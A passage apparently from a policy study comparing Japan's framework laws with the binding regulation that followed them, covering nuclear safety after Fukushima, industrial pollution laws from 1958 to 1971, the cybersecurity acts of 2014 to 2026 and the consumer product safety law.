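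NISA treated earthquakes and tsunamis in much the same way. It knew that the plant needed reinforcement to meet new earthquake guidelines, but it left the work to TEPCO's initiative. By March 2011, TEPCO had completed none of the required reinforcement on the three reactors that later failed. Both organisations had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, but NISA wrote no rule to address this and TEPCO took no precautions. NISA also did not tell TEPCO about safety measures that the United States had ordered after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident.

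New rules could interrupt the operation of TEPCO's reactors and weaken its position in lawsuits, so it resisted them through the electricity companies' lobbying association. The regulators went along because they had assured the public for years that the plants were safe, and demanding major improvements would have suggested otherwise. In effect, their earlier assurances took the place of better rules. This supports a narrower version of the substitution view, in which a state that has vouched for a technology finds it awkward to tighten control.

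Even binding rules can give people false reassurance. A ten-year review by the private Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident describes "homework style" regulation, in which the authority sets tasks, the operator completes them, and passing is treated as a guarantee of safety. The review contrasts this with an American approach that sets an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and lets the operator choose the method. Under homework-style regulation, an operator can complete every task while a known danger remains unaddressed.

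The Diet's commission wrote that NISA's place in METI made matters worse, but it also found that the regulators lacked expertise. The Nuclear Safety Commission tolerated the same delays even though it was outside METI. In his foreword to the report, the chairman puts much of the blame on Japanese culture, including deference to authority. That explanation is hard to test, and the report's conclusions give more weight to organisations and regulatory systems, which a legislature can change.

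The commission also criticised Japan's nuclear laws, finding that their primary purpose had been promotion and that legislators had amended them piecemeal after particular accidents. So although the Reactor Regulation Act was binding from the start, officials applied it within a policy whose main aim was to keep building and running reactors.

### Separating the regulator from the promoters

In June 2012, the Diet passed a law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). Its own commission reported about two weeks later, so the commission's findings can't have prompted the reform, although earlier inquiries and public anger over the accident had also pointed toward reform. The authority began work in September and took over reactor licensing from METI.

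The NRA belongs administratively to the environment ministry, but the law requires its five commissioners to exercise their powers independently. The prime minister appoints them with the consent of both houses of the Diet. The reform also allowed the NRA to apply new standards to existing reactors. Under the old system, an operator could keep running a plant that no longer met the standards for a licence.

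The NRA is the first body in this field that meets the definition of a dedicated regulator. NISA worked on safety but doesn't qualify, because it depended on the METI minister for its legal authority. Japan enacted its first binding nuclear duty a year and a half after the framework law, and the law creating a dedicated regulator about 56 and a half years after it. A study that recorded only the first date would count nuclear power among the great successes of framework legislation.

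The separation has also proved easier to change than its designers may have hoped. In 2023 the Diet moved the limit on how long reactors may operate from the Reactor Regulation Act to an electricity law that METI administers. The NRA still has to approve the safety of ageing reactors, so this was far from a return to the old system. But METI regained a decision that the 2012 reform had given to the NRA, and one of the NRA's five commissioners voted against the agency's part in the change.

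### A flaw in the design, or a result of promotion?

Defenders of framework laws can reply that the nuclear case is evidence of bad institutional design and only weak evidence about promotion laws. The Basic Act remained in force throughout and did not prevent Japan from introducing licensing in 1957 or an independent regulator in 2012. It also did not put NISA inside METI, since that decision came 45 years after the Act. The chairman of NAIIC traced the drive for nuclear power to the oil shocks of the 1970s, after which government and business embraced it as a way to achieve energy security. Japan would have had that motive even without the Act.

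American history supports the reply. The United States had no framework law like Japan's, and its Atomic Energy Act of 1954 contained binding rules. Yet the Act had one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power. The conflict of interest can evidently arise without a law like Japan's.

A framework law can also include provisions that later regulation builds on. Inoue and Kamata (2025), in *Japan’s emerging framework for responsible AI*, argue that the AI law's provisions on transparency, safety and international alignment "may foreshadow future regulation". The Basic Act foreshadowed regulation much more explicitly, by referring to a separate law on reactors.

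The reply is convincing on the existence of binding rules but weaker on enforcement, because putting promotion first makes the design flaw more likely. The ministry that promotes a technology hires the engineers, builds contacts with companies and gathers the data, so it is the convenient place to find inspectors when the state later needs them. Japan's AISI has no regulatory powers, but it already operates within an agency that METI oversees. Convenience is a plausible reason to start with this arrangement, but a poor reason to keep it after the field has grown.

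A government can correct the arrangement before a catastrophe. The US Congress voted in 1974 to split the Atomic Energy Commission and create a separate regulator, five years before the country's worst commercial reactor accident, at Three Mile Island. Japan had a similar opportunity when it reorganised its ministries in 2001, less than two years after a fatal accident at a uranium plant in Tokaimura, but it put the new safety agency inside METI.

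## The view that accidents and foreign rules decide, and its best example, industrial pollution

Japan created an independent nuclear regulator only after the Fukushima accident. Supporters of a third view, the shock view, would call this the normal order. They think binding rules come when an accident or a foreign government makes it too hard for a government to do nothing, whether or not a framework law exists. If they are right, framework laws do less to help or hinder binding rules than supporters of the preparation and substitution views think.

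Examples that fit this view are easy to find. Japan tightened its personal data law after a large leak in 2014 and with EU rules in mind. The government outlined penalties for AI companies in 2026, while AI-assisted attacks were rising. The space acts of 2016 are harder to explain this way, because no accident preceded them and the treaty behind them was almost 50 years old.

### How an accident becomes a law

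In a 1984 book on American policymaking, the political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known theory of why governments suddenly take up a problem. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises it as three independent streams running at the same time. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should deal with. The policy stream contains proposals, which experts may have worked on for years, and the politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. A new law becomes possible when the streams meet in a "window of opportunity". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that most windows close before anyone can use them.

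Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland later defined it more strictly, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) adopts his definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must cause harm or reveal the possibility of harm to a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska met all these conditions. It broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

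Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events, because nobody can know beforehand how much attention they will attract. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of them change the leading issues in their field. They lead to new laws less often. DeLeo and colleagues note that American school shootings attract enormous attention but don't often lead to new policy, and that a window for policy change usually opens after several similar events rather than one. Some laws passed after a disaster only add money to existing programmes.

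The theory allows framework laws a larger role than the shock view does. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that a solution may have to exist before policymakers turn to a problem, because their attention often moves on before anyone can develop one from scratch. A framework law could keep officials and expert panels drafting while policymakers attend to other problems. The shock view therefore holds only if someone else, such as a ministry or an opposition party, would have had a usable draft ready without the law.

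### Pressure from abroad

Foreign rules can influence domestic law through trade. A company that sells in a large foreign market must meet the standards there. Once it has paid for the changes, it loses little if its own government adopts the same standards, and it may gain if its domestic rivals then have to pay too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the European Union's influence of this kind. An importing country can also threaten to restrict foreign goods, complaining that lax rules give their producers an unfair cost advantage.

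Treaties put the obligation on the government, and they seem to work faster when they are precise. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits with deadlines on named chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Japan's ozone law took effect in 1988, according to a timeline in the Association for Asian Studies' *Postwar Environmental Changes in Japan*. The Outer Space Treaty set no deadline, which may help explain why Japan's licensing law took so long.

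### Pollution rules without a basic act

Industrial pollution is the best Japanese example for the view that accidents and foreign rules decide whether binding regulation follows, partly because the first binding rules did not come from a framework law. Goto's (2023) history of the Environment Agency's founding, *環境庁設立史*, begins in 1951, when a government advisory body called for a water pollution law. Industry, led by the coal companies, blocked the law. Officials drafted another bill in 1957, but it stalled early in 1958 because the ministries disagreed and an election intervened.

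Then, in the spring of 1958, fishermen from Urayasu came into conflict with a paper mill on the Edo River over its black waste water. The government sent two water bills to the Diet that October, and they became Japan's first national laws to control pollution. This fits Kingdon's theory closely, because the problem was old and a draft already existed when the conflict occurred.

But the new rules were weak. Water standards applied only in areas that the government designated, and five ministries and agencies had to agree before the responsible council could formally discuss a standard. A smoke law followed in 1962, enforced mainly by prefectural governors. The health ministry shared responsibility for it with the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), METI's predecessor, which also promoted the industries the law covered.

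### The basic act and its harmony clause

Events also helped to produce the Basic Act for Environmental Pollution Control of 1967. *1970年代日本の産業公害規制政策に関するノート* (矢作 2006) traces the act largely to air pollution in the industrial city of Yokkaichi and to protests in 1963 and 1964 that stopped a similar complex at Mishima and Numazu. The health ministry wanted a pollution committee with powers of its own, but the government chose a council of ministers under the prime minister, which was much closer to what industry had asked for. Keidanren, the main business federation, had at first opposed any basic act as premature. According to *公害国会の見取り図*, Mori's study of the politics of pollution control, it then sought a clause that would weaken the act.

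Article 1 of the original act required protection of the "living environment" to be in harmony with the sound development of the economy, and Article 9 applied the same condition to environmental standards. Neither clause applied it to the protection of human health.

Despite the harmony clause, this act differed from the usual promotion law. In 環境省's oral history *環境基本法の制定（1993年）*, the former official Masuhara recalls that the act consisted mainly of provisions intended for regulation, because lives were at stake. Article 10 required the government to regulate emissions into air and water. Article 21 required it to set up systems for settling disputes and helping victims. Under Article 22, a separate law would set how much companies paid towards public anti-pollution works. In this respect the act resembles the Basic Space Act, which explicitly orders regulation, more than it resembles Japan's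 AI law.

The government carried out part of this programme quickly. The health ministry published outlines of an air pollution law and a noise law in December 1967, four months after the basic act took effect, and the Diet passed both in 1968. The ministry had wanted to require permits for large sources of smoke. After negotiations with other ministries, the air law instead required operators to notify the authorities and meet emission limits, which were stricter for new sources in badly polluted areas. The air law therefore reached level 3 on the scale less than a year after the basic act.

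### From the smog to the Pollution Diet

Between 1967 and 1969, victims of pollution diseases filed four major lawsuits, over mercury poisoning in Minamata and Niigata, cadmium poisoning in Toyama and respiratory disease in Yokkaichi. Fishermen in Minamata had protested against the chemical company Chisso as early as 1959, but research that Mori cites found that the large newspapers hardly covered the disease until September 1968, when the government officially named Chisso as the source. Minamata therefore fits the shock view poorly. Although it was one of the worst industrial disasters in Japanese history, it developed too slowly to become a focusing event.

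Local governments moved faster than the national government. Tokyo voters elected Ryokichi Minobe governor in April 1967 after he campaigned on a promise of blue skies. Tokyo's 1969 pollution ordinance was strict enough that critics suspected it was illegal, but a year later Minobe already considered it out of date.

On 18 July 1970, photochemical smog, a haze that forms when sunlight acts on exhaust gases, made people in Tokyo ill. Newspapers had already been reporting on lead, cadmium and industrial sludge for months. Six days after the smog, Prime Minister Sato noted the bad air and the press outcry in his diary, and added that the race for governor seemed to have begun. His Liberal Democratic Party was struggling to find anyone to run against Minobe in April 1971. On 28 July the government announced a pollution headquarters, led by Sato and staffed by officials from 14 ministries and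 agencies.

The session that became known as the Pollution Diet opened on 24 November, and by 18 December the Diet had passed all 14 of the government's pollution bills. According to Mori, the main changes included national air pollution rules in place of area-by-area ones, controls on soil contamination, and permission for local governments to set stricter limits. The Diet also deleted the harmony clause from the basic act and related laws. Business leaders had dropped their opposition shortly before the session, apparently because they thought they could concede the principle and still protect their interests in the details. The Environment Agency opened on 1 July 1971, just under four years after the basic act.

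Foreign pressure may also have contributed. Mori cites another scholar, Matsuno, who argues that American pressure was decisive. In a message to Congress in February 1970, President Nixon criticised companies that had neglected pollution control. The United States and Japan were then in a bitter dispute over textile exports. In August, a US government report noted that the cost of pollution control affected trade competitiveness and named Japan as the first choice for bilateral cooperation. Sato met Nixon's chief environmental adviser in October and proposed regular talks.

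The August report and the October meeting came too late to explain why Sato created the headquarters in July, although they could have influenced the bills. Nixon's plan for an Environmental Protection Agency, which he sent to Congress on 9 July, is a better candidate. Goto records that the next day a member of Japan's ruling party asked in a Diet committee whether Japan should unify its pollution administration in the same way. But both governments may also have been responding to the same change in opinion. In *環境をめぐる政策の発展経過*, Hashimoto, the first head of the health ministry's pollution section, places the rise of environmental policy around 1970 in the United States, Japan, the United Nations and the OECD, the organisation of industrialised economies.

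### A cause or a convenient vehicle

A framework law helps to cause a later rule if, without it, legislators would have acted later, adopted something weaker or done nothing. If they would have passed much the same rule at about the same time anyway, the framework law was only a convenient way to do it. Researchers can't observe what would have happened in the 1960s without the basic act, but they can check when later rules were passed, who prepared them, what they contain, and what happened after similar shocks where no framework law existed.

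The timing in 1968 supports the view that the basic act led to the air law. The health ministry began drafting as soon as the act was in force, and no single accident explains why it started then. In its 1968 white paper, the ministry described putting the act's provisions into practice as a major task for the government from then on. However, the air law replaced the smoke law of 1962, so the basic act probably led to stronger binding rules in this field rather than the first ones.

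The act's own council of ministers did much less in 1970. It had first met more than seven months after the act took effect, and its May 1970 meeting was only its seventh. Goto explains that the council was a poor place to work out new policy because ministers could not send deputies and the act gave the secretariat to the health ministry. Sato's government bypassed the council by setting up a headquarters through a cabinet decision, which needed no statute. A government that wants to act can evidently create such a body within days.

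The act mattered more through the work officials had already done under it. The Diet had passed a relief law for victims in December 1969, and the Pollution Dispute Settlement Act followed in the spring of 1970. Both met demands in Article 21 and came before the smog. The headquarters' senior official had just run the health ministry's pollution department. One of the 14 laws settled what companies would pay towards public works, as Article 22 had promised three years earlier. 浜中 (2018), who joined the ministry in 1969, recalls that the basic act and the individual acts had by then begun to put a system in place. Without these preparations, the government would have found it much harder to finish 14 bills in four months.

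Deleting the harmony clause was different, because the Diet was correcting the basic act, not carrying it out. On 12 June, five weeks before the smog, the health minister had already told officials to consider the deletion, so the idea did not come from the smog. The smog and the coming elections made the deletion politically possible, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

A comparison with 1958 also suggests that preparation improved the result. The 1958 shock came when there was no framework law and led to two weak statutes, while the 1970 shock came after one had passed and led to a thorough reform. But the public was also much angrier in 1970, and the ruling party was losing support in the cities, so the basic act can't explain all of the difference.

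Official histories do little to show whether the basic act caused Japan's later pollution policies. A later government plan on the Asia Pacific Energy Portal describes the policies as "implemented based upon" the basic act and a nature conservation law. That is accurate about their legal form, but it would be just as accurate if the policies had other causes and the act only gave them a legal basis. The act may even have caused some delay. Mori suggests that its passage led Sato to stop thinking about pollution for a time, as the substitution view would predict.

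The basic act probably strengthened the rules of 1968 and made those of 1970 quicker to write. Public anger and the fear of losing elections better explain why the government acted in 1970 and gave up the harmony clause.

### Where the three views part

The views differ on whether binding rules usually follow a framework law, and how fast. The preparation view predicts that they will, while the substitution view predicts that they will be rare, late or poorly enforced. The shock view predicts no typical interval between the law and binding rules, because the timing depends on when an accident happens or a foreign government applies pressure.

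Even if binding rules nearly always followed a framework law, the law might not have helped cause them, and counting the years between them can't show whether it did. Supporters of the preparation view need cases in which a framework law's instructions, plans or panels changed the timing or content of later rules. Supporters of the substitution view need evidence that legislators or the public felt less urgency after the law passed. The strongest support for the shock view would come from fields where similar accidents led to similar rules with and without a framework law.

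Another dispute is whether promotion builds the capacity to enforce rules. A promoting ministry's staff and contacts can help a regulator, but in nuclear power those close ties made officials reluctant to use their powers. In pollution control, by contrast, the framework law brought little capacity of any kind. In 1970 the health ministry's pollution department had 30 permanent posts, and the ministry spent about ¥900 million on pollution out of a budget of more than ¥1 trillion.

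## Cybersecurity in Japan: from a coordinating law in 2014 to reporting duties in 2025

The Basic Act on Cybersecurity, which the Diet passed in November 2014, did more than the 1967 pollution act to build up the government's own organisation. It gave a coordinating office firmer legal backing, and that office now has a budget of almost ¥13 billion a year. But the act gave the government no power over companies, and infrastructure operators had no general duty to report cyberattacks until October 2026.

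### A law that asked for effort

The Diet enacted the Basic Act on Cybersecurity on 6 November 2014, according to a client note by the law firm Jones Day, *Diet Passes The Basic Act Of Cybersecurity* (2015). The original text, Japanese Law Translation's *The Basic Act on Cybersecurity* (2014), defines cybersecurity as the measures needed to prevent electronic information from leaking, disappearing or being damaged, and to keep computer systems and networks safe and reliable. The definition is broad enough to cover accidents as well as attacks.

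The act combines protection with promotion. Its first principle stresses the free flow of information and innovation, and Article 19 commits the government to making cybersecurity a "growth industry" that creates jobs. Under Article 6, operators of critical infrastructure (services whose failure could seriously disrupt daily life or the economy) "are to make an effort to" protect their systems "voluntarily and proactively" and to cooperate with the government. Article 7 has similar wording for other businesses, and under Article 9, citizens should pay attention to security. Articles 6, 7 and 9 all impose duties of effort, level 1 on the scale, and the original act had no penalties.

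The strategic headquarters was weaker than its counterparts for space and AI. Its head was the chief cabinet secretary, who coordinates the ministries for the prime minister, and its members were selected ministers and outside experts, not the whole cabinet. It could set security standards for ministries, audit them, investigate serious incidents and recommend changes. Ministries had to hand over information when asked, but the headquarters could only request cooperation from companies.

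The Cabinet Secretariat did the daily work through the National Information Security Center (NISC), an office it had run since 2005. In January 2015 the government turned this office into the National center of Incident readiness and Strategy for Cybersecurity, and kept the acronym.

The act also contained two provisions that could have led to binding rules. Article 10 required the government to take the legislative and financial measures needed for its cybersecurity policies. A supplementary article required it only to examine how to strengthen the defence of infrastructure against serious attacks, and set no deadline. The supplementary article was still closer to safety regulation than anything in Article 10 of the AI law.

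### Tightening in steps, 2016 to 2022

The act's first test came in May 2015, about six months after it passed, when attackers used infected emails to break into the Japan Pension Service and stole about 1.25 million personal records. The service is a public corporation, but the act let the headquarters investigate serious incidents only in national administrative bodies such as ministries. The breach exposed this gap, and in April 2016 the Diet extended the government's monitoring and investigations to independent administrative agencies and designated public corporations, including the Pension Service. But the amendment put no new security duties on private infrastructure operators.

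The next amendment, in December 2018, applied to companies, but only those that volunteered. With the Tokyo Olympics approaching, the government wanted organisations to share warnings of attacks sooner, but many companies were reluctant to reveal their weaknesses. The Diet therefore created a Cybersecurity Council whose members had to keep shared information secret. Japanese Law Translation's text of the amended act includes a penal chapter, which the 2014 version lacked. The 2016 amendment had introduced penalties for leaks by staff of outside bodies working for the headquarters, and the 2018 amendment extended them to the council. Leaking the council's secrets carried up to a year in prison or a fine of ¥500,000.

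But a company could avoid the duty by staying out of the council. The penalty protected the information that members exchanged, and did not require anyone to secure a computer or report an attack to the state. Dating binding cybersecurity regulation from 2018 would therefore be misleading.

Compulsory rules for infrastructure operators came from a different law, the Economic Security Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in May 2022. Under the act, ministers designate the most important operators in sectors such as electricity, finance and telecommunications. A designated operator must submit a plan before it installs critical equipment or hires another company to maintain it, and then normally wait 30 days. The minister can recommend changes, and can order them if the operator refuses. Going ahead without submitting a plan is punishable by up to two years in prison or a ¥1 million fine.

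The screening began in May 2024. It works much like prior approval, so it belongs at level 4 on the scale, although the minister does not issue a licence. It covers only the danger that a hostile state could use a supplier's product to sabotage an essential service, and sets no rules for running the equipment securely afterwards. The government introduced it because of worries about foreign suppliers and the wider rivalry between states, not in response to a major accident in Japan. It put the rules in an economic security law rather than the Basic Act on Cybersecurity.

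### Registering equipment and reporting attacks

On 16 May 2025 the Diet passed two laws on "active cyber defence", which means acting on signs of an attack before it does serious damage. One creates duties for infrastructure operators and lets the government analyse communications data. The other amends existing laws, including those on the police and the armed forces, so that the state can disable hostile servers. The main official guide is *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), by the National Cybersecurity Office, which replaced NISC.

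The duties apply to the operators that ministers designate under the Economic Security Promotion Act. In July 2025 there were 257 in 15 sectors, including 64 in finance, 48 in electricity, 32 in ports and one in the postal sector. By July 2026 the total was 258, according to the security company Trend Micro's guide *「能動的サイバー防御」で組織は何に備えるべきか* (2026).

Each operator must register computers whose compromise could stop or weaken its critical equipment. It gives the product name and other details to the minister for its sector, and the minister passes them to the prime minister. If someone breaks into one of these computers, or the operator discovers an event that could lead to a break-in, the operator must report it to the minister and the prime minister. When officials learn of a flaw in a product, they can use the register to see which operators depend on it.

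An operator that fails to report an incident commits an offence only if it also ignores an order to correct the failure. The maximum fine is then ¥2 million. Refusing a related demand for documents carries a fine of up to ¥300,000. These sums are small for a large bank or power company, so the system probably relies more on operators' wish to stay on good terms with their ministries. The law does not punish a company for being attacked, which should make honest reports more likely.

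The reporting duty is at level 2 on the scale. It can overlap with other duties; an AI-assisted attack on a power company, for example, might also fall under the reporting duty in the draft AI amendment. The 2025 laws add no general duty to keep systems secure. They give companies that make or sell computers and software only a new duty of effort to design them securely and keep customers informed. If officials find a flaw in a product that a designated operator uses, the minister can request, but not require, that the supplier deal with it.

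General security standards still depend mostly on the ministries. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune describe unified standards for 16 infrastructure sectors that the headquarters adopted in July 2026 and planned to apply from October. The standards cover backups, access controls and monitoring, among other things. They are mainly addressed to government bodies, which are supposed to write them into each sector's safety standards, so how far they bind a company depends on its sector's law. Some of those laws are older than the Basic Act. Telecommunications companies, for example, already had to report serious service failures.

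### What the state may do to a hostile server

Attackers usually work through other people's hijacked computers. In 2024, American authorities remotely deleted malware from ordinary routers hijacked by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group. The blogger Jxck, in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* (2026), points out that such an operation looks much like the unauthorised access that Japanese law forbids. The Diet therefore had to specify who could carry out these operations and when.

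Specially designated police officers may act if they find an actual or suspected attack and serious harm to life, health or property is likely without urgent action. They can order the administrator of the attacking computer to take measures, or access that computer remotely themselves. Once inside, they can stop or delete the attack software and change the settings to lock the attacker out.

Most attacks come through computers abroad, which makes acting against them legally delicate. Unless officers have good reason to think the computer is in Japan, only the National Police Agency may act, and it must consult the foreign minister first. If the operation would violate another country's sovereignty, the government intends to rely on doctrines such as "necessity" in international law. Necessity can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest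 from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state.

The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to use the same powers alongside the police. This is allowed only when a highly organised attack from abroad threatens important computers and the military's special skills or information are indispensable. Military personnel may also protect computers used by their own forces and by American forces in Japan.

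The second major power helps the government find these servers by letting it obtain communications that enter, leave or pass through Japan, either by agreement with an infrastructure operator or other user, or without consent. Software must pick out technical information relevant to an attack, such as internet addresses and commands, and immediately delete everything else. Officials may not read the text of emails. The power does not cover communications that stay inside Japan, although the ruling party asked the government in October 2026 to study using them, according to 日本時事新聞.

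An independent body, the Japan Active Cyber Defense Oversight Commission, supervises both powers. Both houses of the Diet must consent to the appointment of its chair and four members. Officials need the commission's approval to collect data without consent, and it inspects how they handle the data. They also need its approval before operations against servers, unless there is no time, in which case they must notify it promptly afterwards. During the debate, the lower house strengthened these controls by specifying what the commission must report to the Diet and adding a clause on respecting the secrecy of communications, which the constitution protects.

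The commission oversees the government and does not regulate companies. Operators report to their sector ministers and the prime minister, so by December 2026 Japan still had no dedicated cybersecurity regulator as defined for these comparisons.

### What was in force by December 2026

The government introduced the laws in stages. The dates below come from the Office, Trend Micro, and *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), a report by the security company Recorded Future.

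| Part of the system | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reorganised headquarters and National Cybersecurity Office | Working since July 2025 |
| Oversight commission | Established on 1 April 2026 |
| Incident reports | Required since 1 October 2026 |
| Registration of equipment | Required since 1 October 2026; draft guidance gives operators until 31 March 2027 to register existing equipment |
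| Police and military action against servers | Allowed since 1 October 2026 |
| Collection of communications data | Not yet in force; due by 23 November 2027 |
| Medical sector | Not yet covered; an amendment promulgated in June 2026 must take effect within 18 months |

Recorded Future notes that the reporting duty starts about 13 months before the government gains the data collection powers meant to support detection. It also expects attackers to turn to overseas subsidiaries, suppliers and other targets that the duty doesn't cover.

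The duty does not cover all the Japanese companies that disclosed attacks that autumn. The disclosures began in late September and included the car-sharing service Times Car and the internet group GMO. Car sharing is not one of the 15 sectors. On 26 October, Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to collect information quickly from victims in every industry they oversee, not only infrastructure, and to pass it to the National Cybersecurity Office, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議* (2026). She had to ask because no statute required such companies to report under the new system.

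The magazine FACTA's *後手後手！* (2026) accused the government of reacting too late. The opposition leader Tamaki said the new system might already be obsolete and proposed amending the law to address cyberattacks that use AI (日本時事新聞, *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」*, 2026). The laws had been in force for less than a month, so these criticisms are little evidence of how well the duties work, but they show that political pressure to widen the system began almost immediately.

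### Two answers to how long it took

The delay between the framework law and the first binding duty depends on which duty counts as the first. If prior screening counts, the delay is seven and a half years, from the passage of the Basic Act to that of the Economic Security Promotion Act. It is ten and a half years if the test is a general duty to report incidents. Measured to entry into force, the delays are about nine and a half and almost twelve years.

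The shorter figure fits the counting rule better, because the screening was a new, enforceable duty aimed partly at cyber sabotage. The longer figure better describes the kind of regulation that the Basic Act seemed to encourage. A company with insecure passwords and no backups could pass the equipment screening, and before October 2026 it had no general duty to tell the government when an attacker broke into its systems.

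### From NISC to the National Cybersecurity Office

The Diet also reorganised the institutions set up under the 2014 law. The prime minister now chairs the headquarters, which includes the whole cabinet and sets standards for the government's work on infrastructure security. On 1 July 2025 the National Cybersecurity Office replaced NISC. Its director has the rank of vice-minister and is also a deputy head of the National Security Secretariat, a second post that links cybersecurity to defence and foreign policy.

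The Office's budget rose from ¥10.7 billion in the 2025 fiscal year to ¥12.8 billion in 2026, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's (内閣官房) *令和８年度予算(案)の概要* (2025). The oversight commission received a separate ¥1.4 billion. A more detailed request from the Cabinet Secretariat shows the number of part-time investigators rising from 52 to 64. The Office's budget is only a small part of the government's total cybersecurity budget, which was already ¥212.6 billion in 2024, up from ¥137.9 billion a year earlier, according to the summary *政府のサイバーセキュリティに関する予算*.

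The Office has requested ¥63 billion for 2027, nearly five times its 2026 budget, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (2026). About ¥42 billion is for work connected with the 2025 laws and infrastructure security, up from less than ¥4 billion. The finance ministry may cut the request, and three quarters of the money would come from a special investment programme, so the funding may not last. In November 2026 the government also decided to spend ¥10 billion from its reserves on emergency measures, according to ITmedia NEWS's *サイバー攻撃への緊急対策、「トップガン人材」チーム設立へ 予備費100億円支出* (2026).

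The largest increase has therefore come after the binding laws. The Basic Act kept a central team in place for a decade, longer than Japan's AISI has existed. But the government sought money on this scale only once it had reports to process and operations to run.

### Why Japan acted in 2025

The clearest immediate cause of the 2025 laws is the national security strategy that the cabinet adopted on 16 December 2022. In it, the cabinet promised to raise Japan's cyber defences to at least the level of the leading Western countries. It also called for more information sharing with companies, the use of communications data, powers to enter and disable attackers' servers, and a stronger successor to NISC. The laws follow this list closely. A panel of 17 experts worked out the details between June and November 2024, and the cabinet approved the bills in February 2025. The Diet then debated them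 for more than 39 hours, compared with about four for the Basic Space Act.

The panel was set to work under the security strategy rather than the Basic Act. By then, the Basic Act's instructions to legislate and to examine infrastructure defence had been in force for almost a decade without producing a general reporting duty. The 2025 law used the Economic Security Promotion Act's separate list of operators instead of the Basic Act's category of critical infrastructure. Some of the listed operators had been outside the older voluntary plan for infrastructure.

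Attacks in Japan influenced legislation less than their prominence suggests. In July 2023, ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, stopped container handling at the port of Nagoya for more than two days. The government often cites the incident, but the cabinet had committed to active cyber defence seven months earlier. The attack's clearest effect came in May 2024, when the Diet added port transport to the sectors covered by the Economic Security Promotion Act. After a ransomware attack on a large Osaka hospital in October 2022, legislators took until 2026 to add the medical sector. Both attacks interrupted essential services, so a shock alone can't explain the difference. Hospitals are far more numerous and often short of money, which may have made ministers more reluctant to regulate them.

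The threat also grew steadily between these incidents. A national research institute recorded 63.2 billion packets of attack-related traffic in 2015 and 686.2 billion in 2024. This growth gave the government a reason to act that didn't depend on any single incident.

Foreign examples probably mattered more than any one attack in Japan. The Office's guide lists laws on infrastructure security or incident reporting that the European Union, Britain, Australia and the United States passed between 2016 and 2022. It also cites American and Canadian operations against hostile servers. The evidence that allies directly pressed Japan is weaker. The strategy's use of a Western benchmark and the protection of American military computers suggest that the alliance was important, but they don't show that the American government demanded these laws, and an official guide would be unlikely to mention such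 a demand.

The substitution view has some support. For years the government relied on a voluntary plan for infrastructure that, according to Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, had no common security standard, did not name the operators it covered, and missed some important ones. A government with such a plan could plausibly claim that the problem was under control. But the amendments of 2016 and 2018 suggest that the Basic Act did not make officials lose interest, and there is little sign that it weakened demand for binding rules.

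The preparation view explains Japan's cybersecurity institutions better than it explains the reporting duties. The 2018 council gave the government a model for the stronger one that replaced it, and NISC gave it a central office to expand. Without them, the system would probably have taken longer to build. But the decision to make reporting compulsory came from a security strategy shaped by foreign threats and foreign laws. On balance, the case supports the shock view if "shock" includes years of mounting attacks and pressure to match other countries, not just a single disaster.

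## Consumer protection in Japan: product rules within years, a regulator after four decades

Japan's Diet passed a general product safety law about five years after the consumer protection framework law, but took 41 years to create a dedicated regulator. Cybersecurity developed in the opposite order, with a central office from the start but no general reporting duty for more than a decade.

### A basic act whose drafters distrusted basic acts

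In December 1967 a lower house committee on prices set up a subcommittee on consumer problems. Its members noted that 14 laws already covered consumer matters, including food hygiene, medicines, electrical appliances and pesticides, as Yamada recounts from the Diet record in *消費者の自立*. But different ministries administered the laws, and legislators had written most of them for other purposes, such as public health or the quality of industrial goods. The subcommittee's chair, Sunada, said that even the officials in charge of the laws felt that the laws no longer suited consumer protection.

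Basic acts were often criticised for exhorting people and changing little. Sunada also told the subcommittee that a basic act of that kind would betray the public's hopes and be worse than none. Yet the bill he and 24 colleagues introduced in April 1968 had the usual form. According to MEXT's comparison of basic acts, the Consumer Protection Basic Act gave responsibilities to the state, local governments and businesses, and a "role" to consumers. Article 6 required the government to take the necessary legislative and financial measures. The act also set up a Consumer Protection Council to coordinate policy, but it had no penalties. Four parties sponsored the bill, and it passed unanimously on 24 May, less than six weeks after its introduction.

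The lower house committee attached a resolution that was more specific than the act. The committee asked the government to consider assigning consumer protection to local government by law, and to set up a centre in each prefecture to give advice and test products. It also called for a review of all laws affecting consumers, new laws where necessary, and an industry system to compensate people harmed by defective goods.

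### Product standards, then rights to sue

The Consumer Product Safety Act of June 1973 was Japan's first general law on the safety of household goods. Under the current version, described in METI's *消費生活用製品安全法の概要*, the government designates products that are especially likely to injure people. Anyone who makes or imports one must notify the authorities, test it against technical standards and keep the test records before applying the PSC safety mark. Shops may not sell or display the product without the mark. A registered laboratory must also check that the riskiest products meet the standards.

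If a substandard product puts people in danger, the minister can forbid the company to use the mark or order it to prevent further harm. These are safety duties, level 3 on the scale. But the act covers few products. In 2025 it applied to 13 categories, including lighters, oil heaters and cots, while the 1961 law on electrical goods covered 457.

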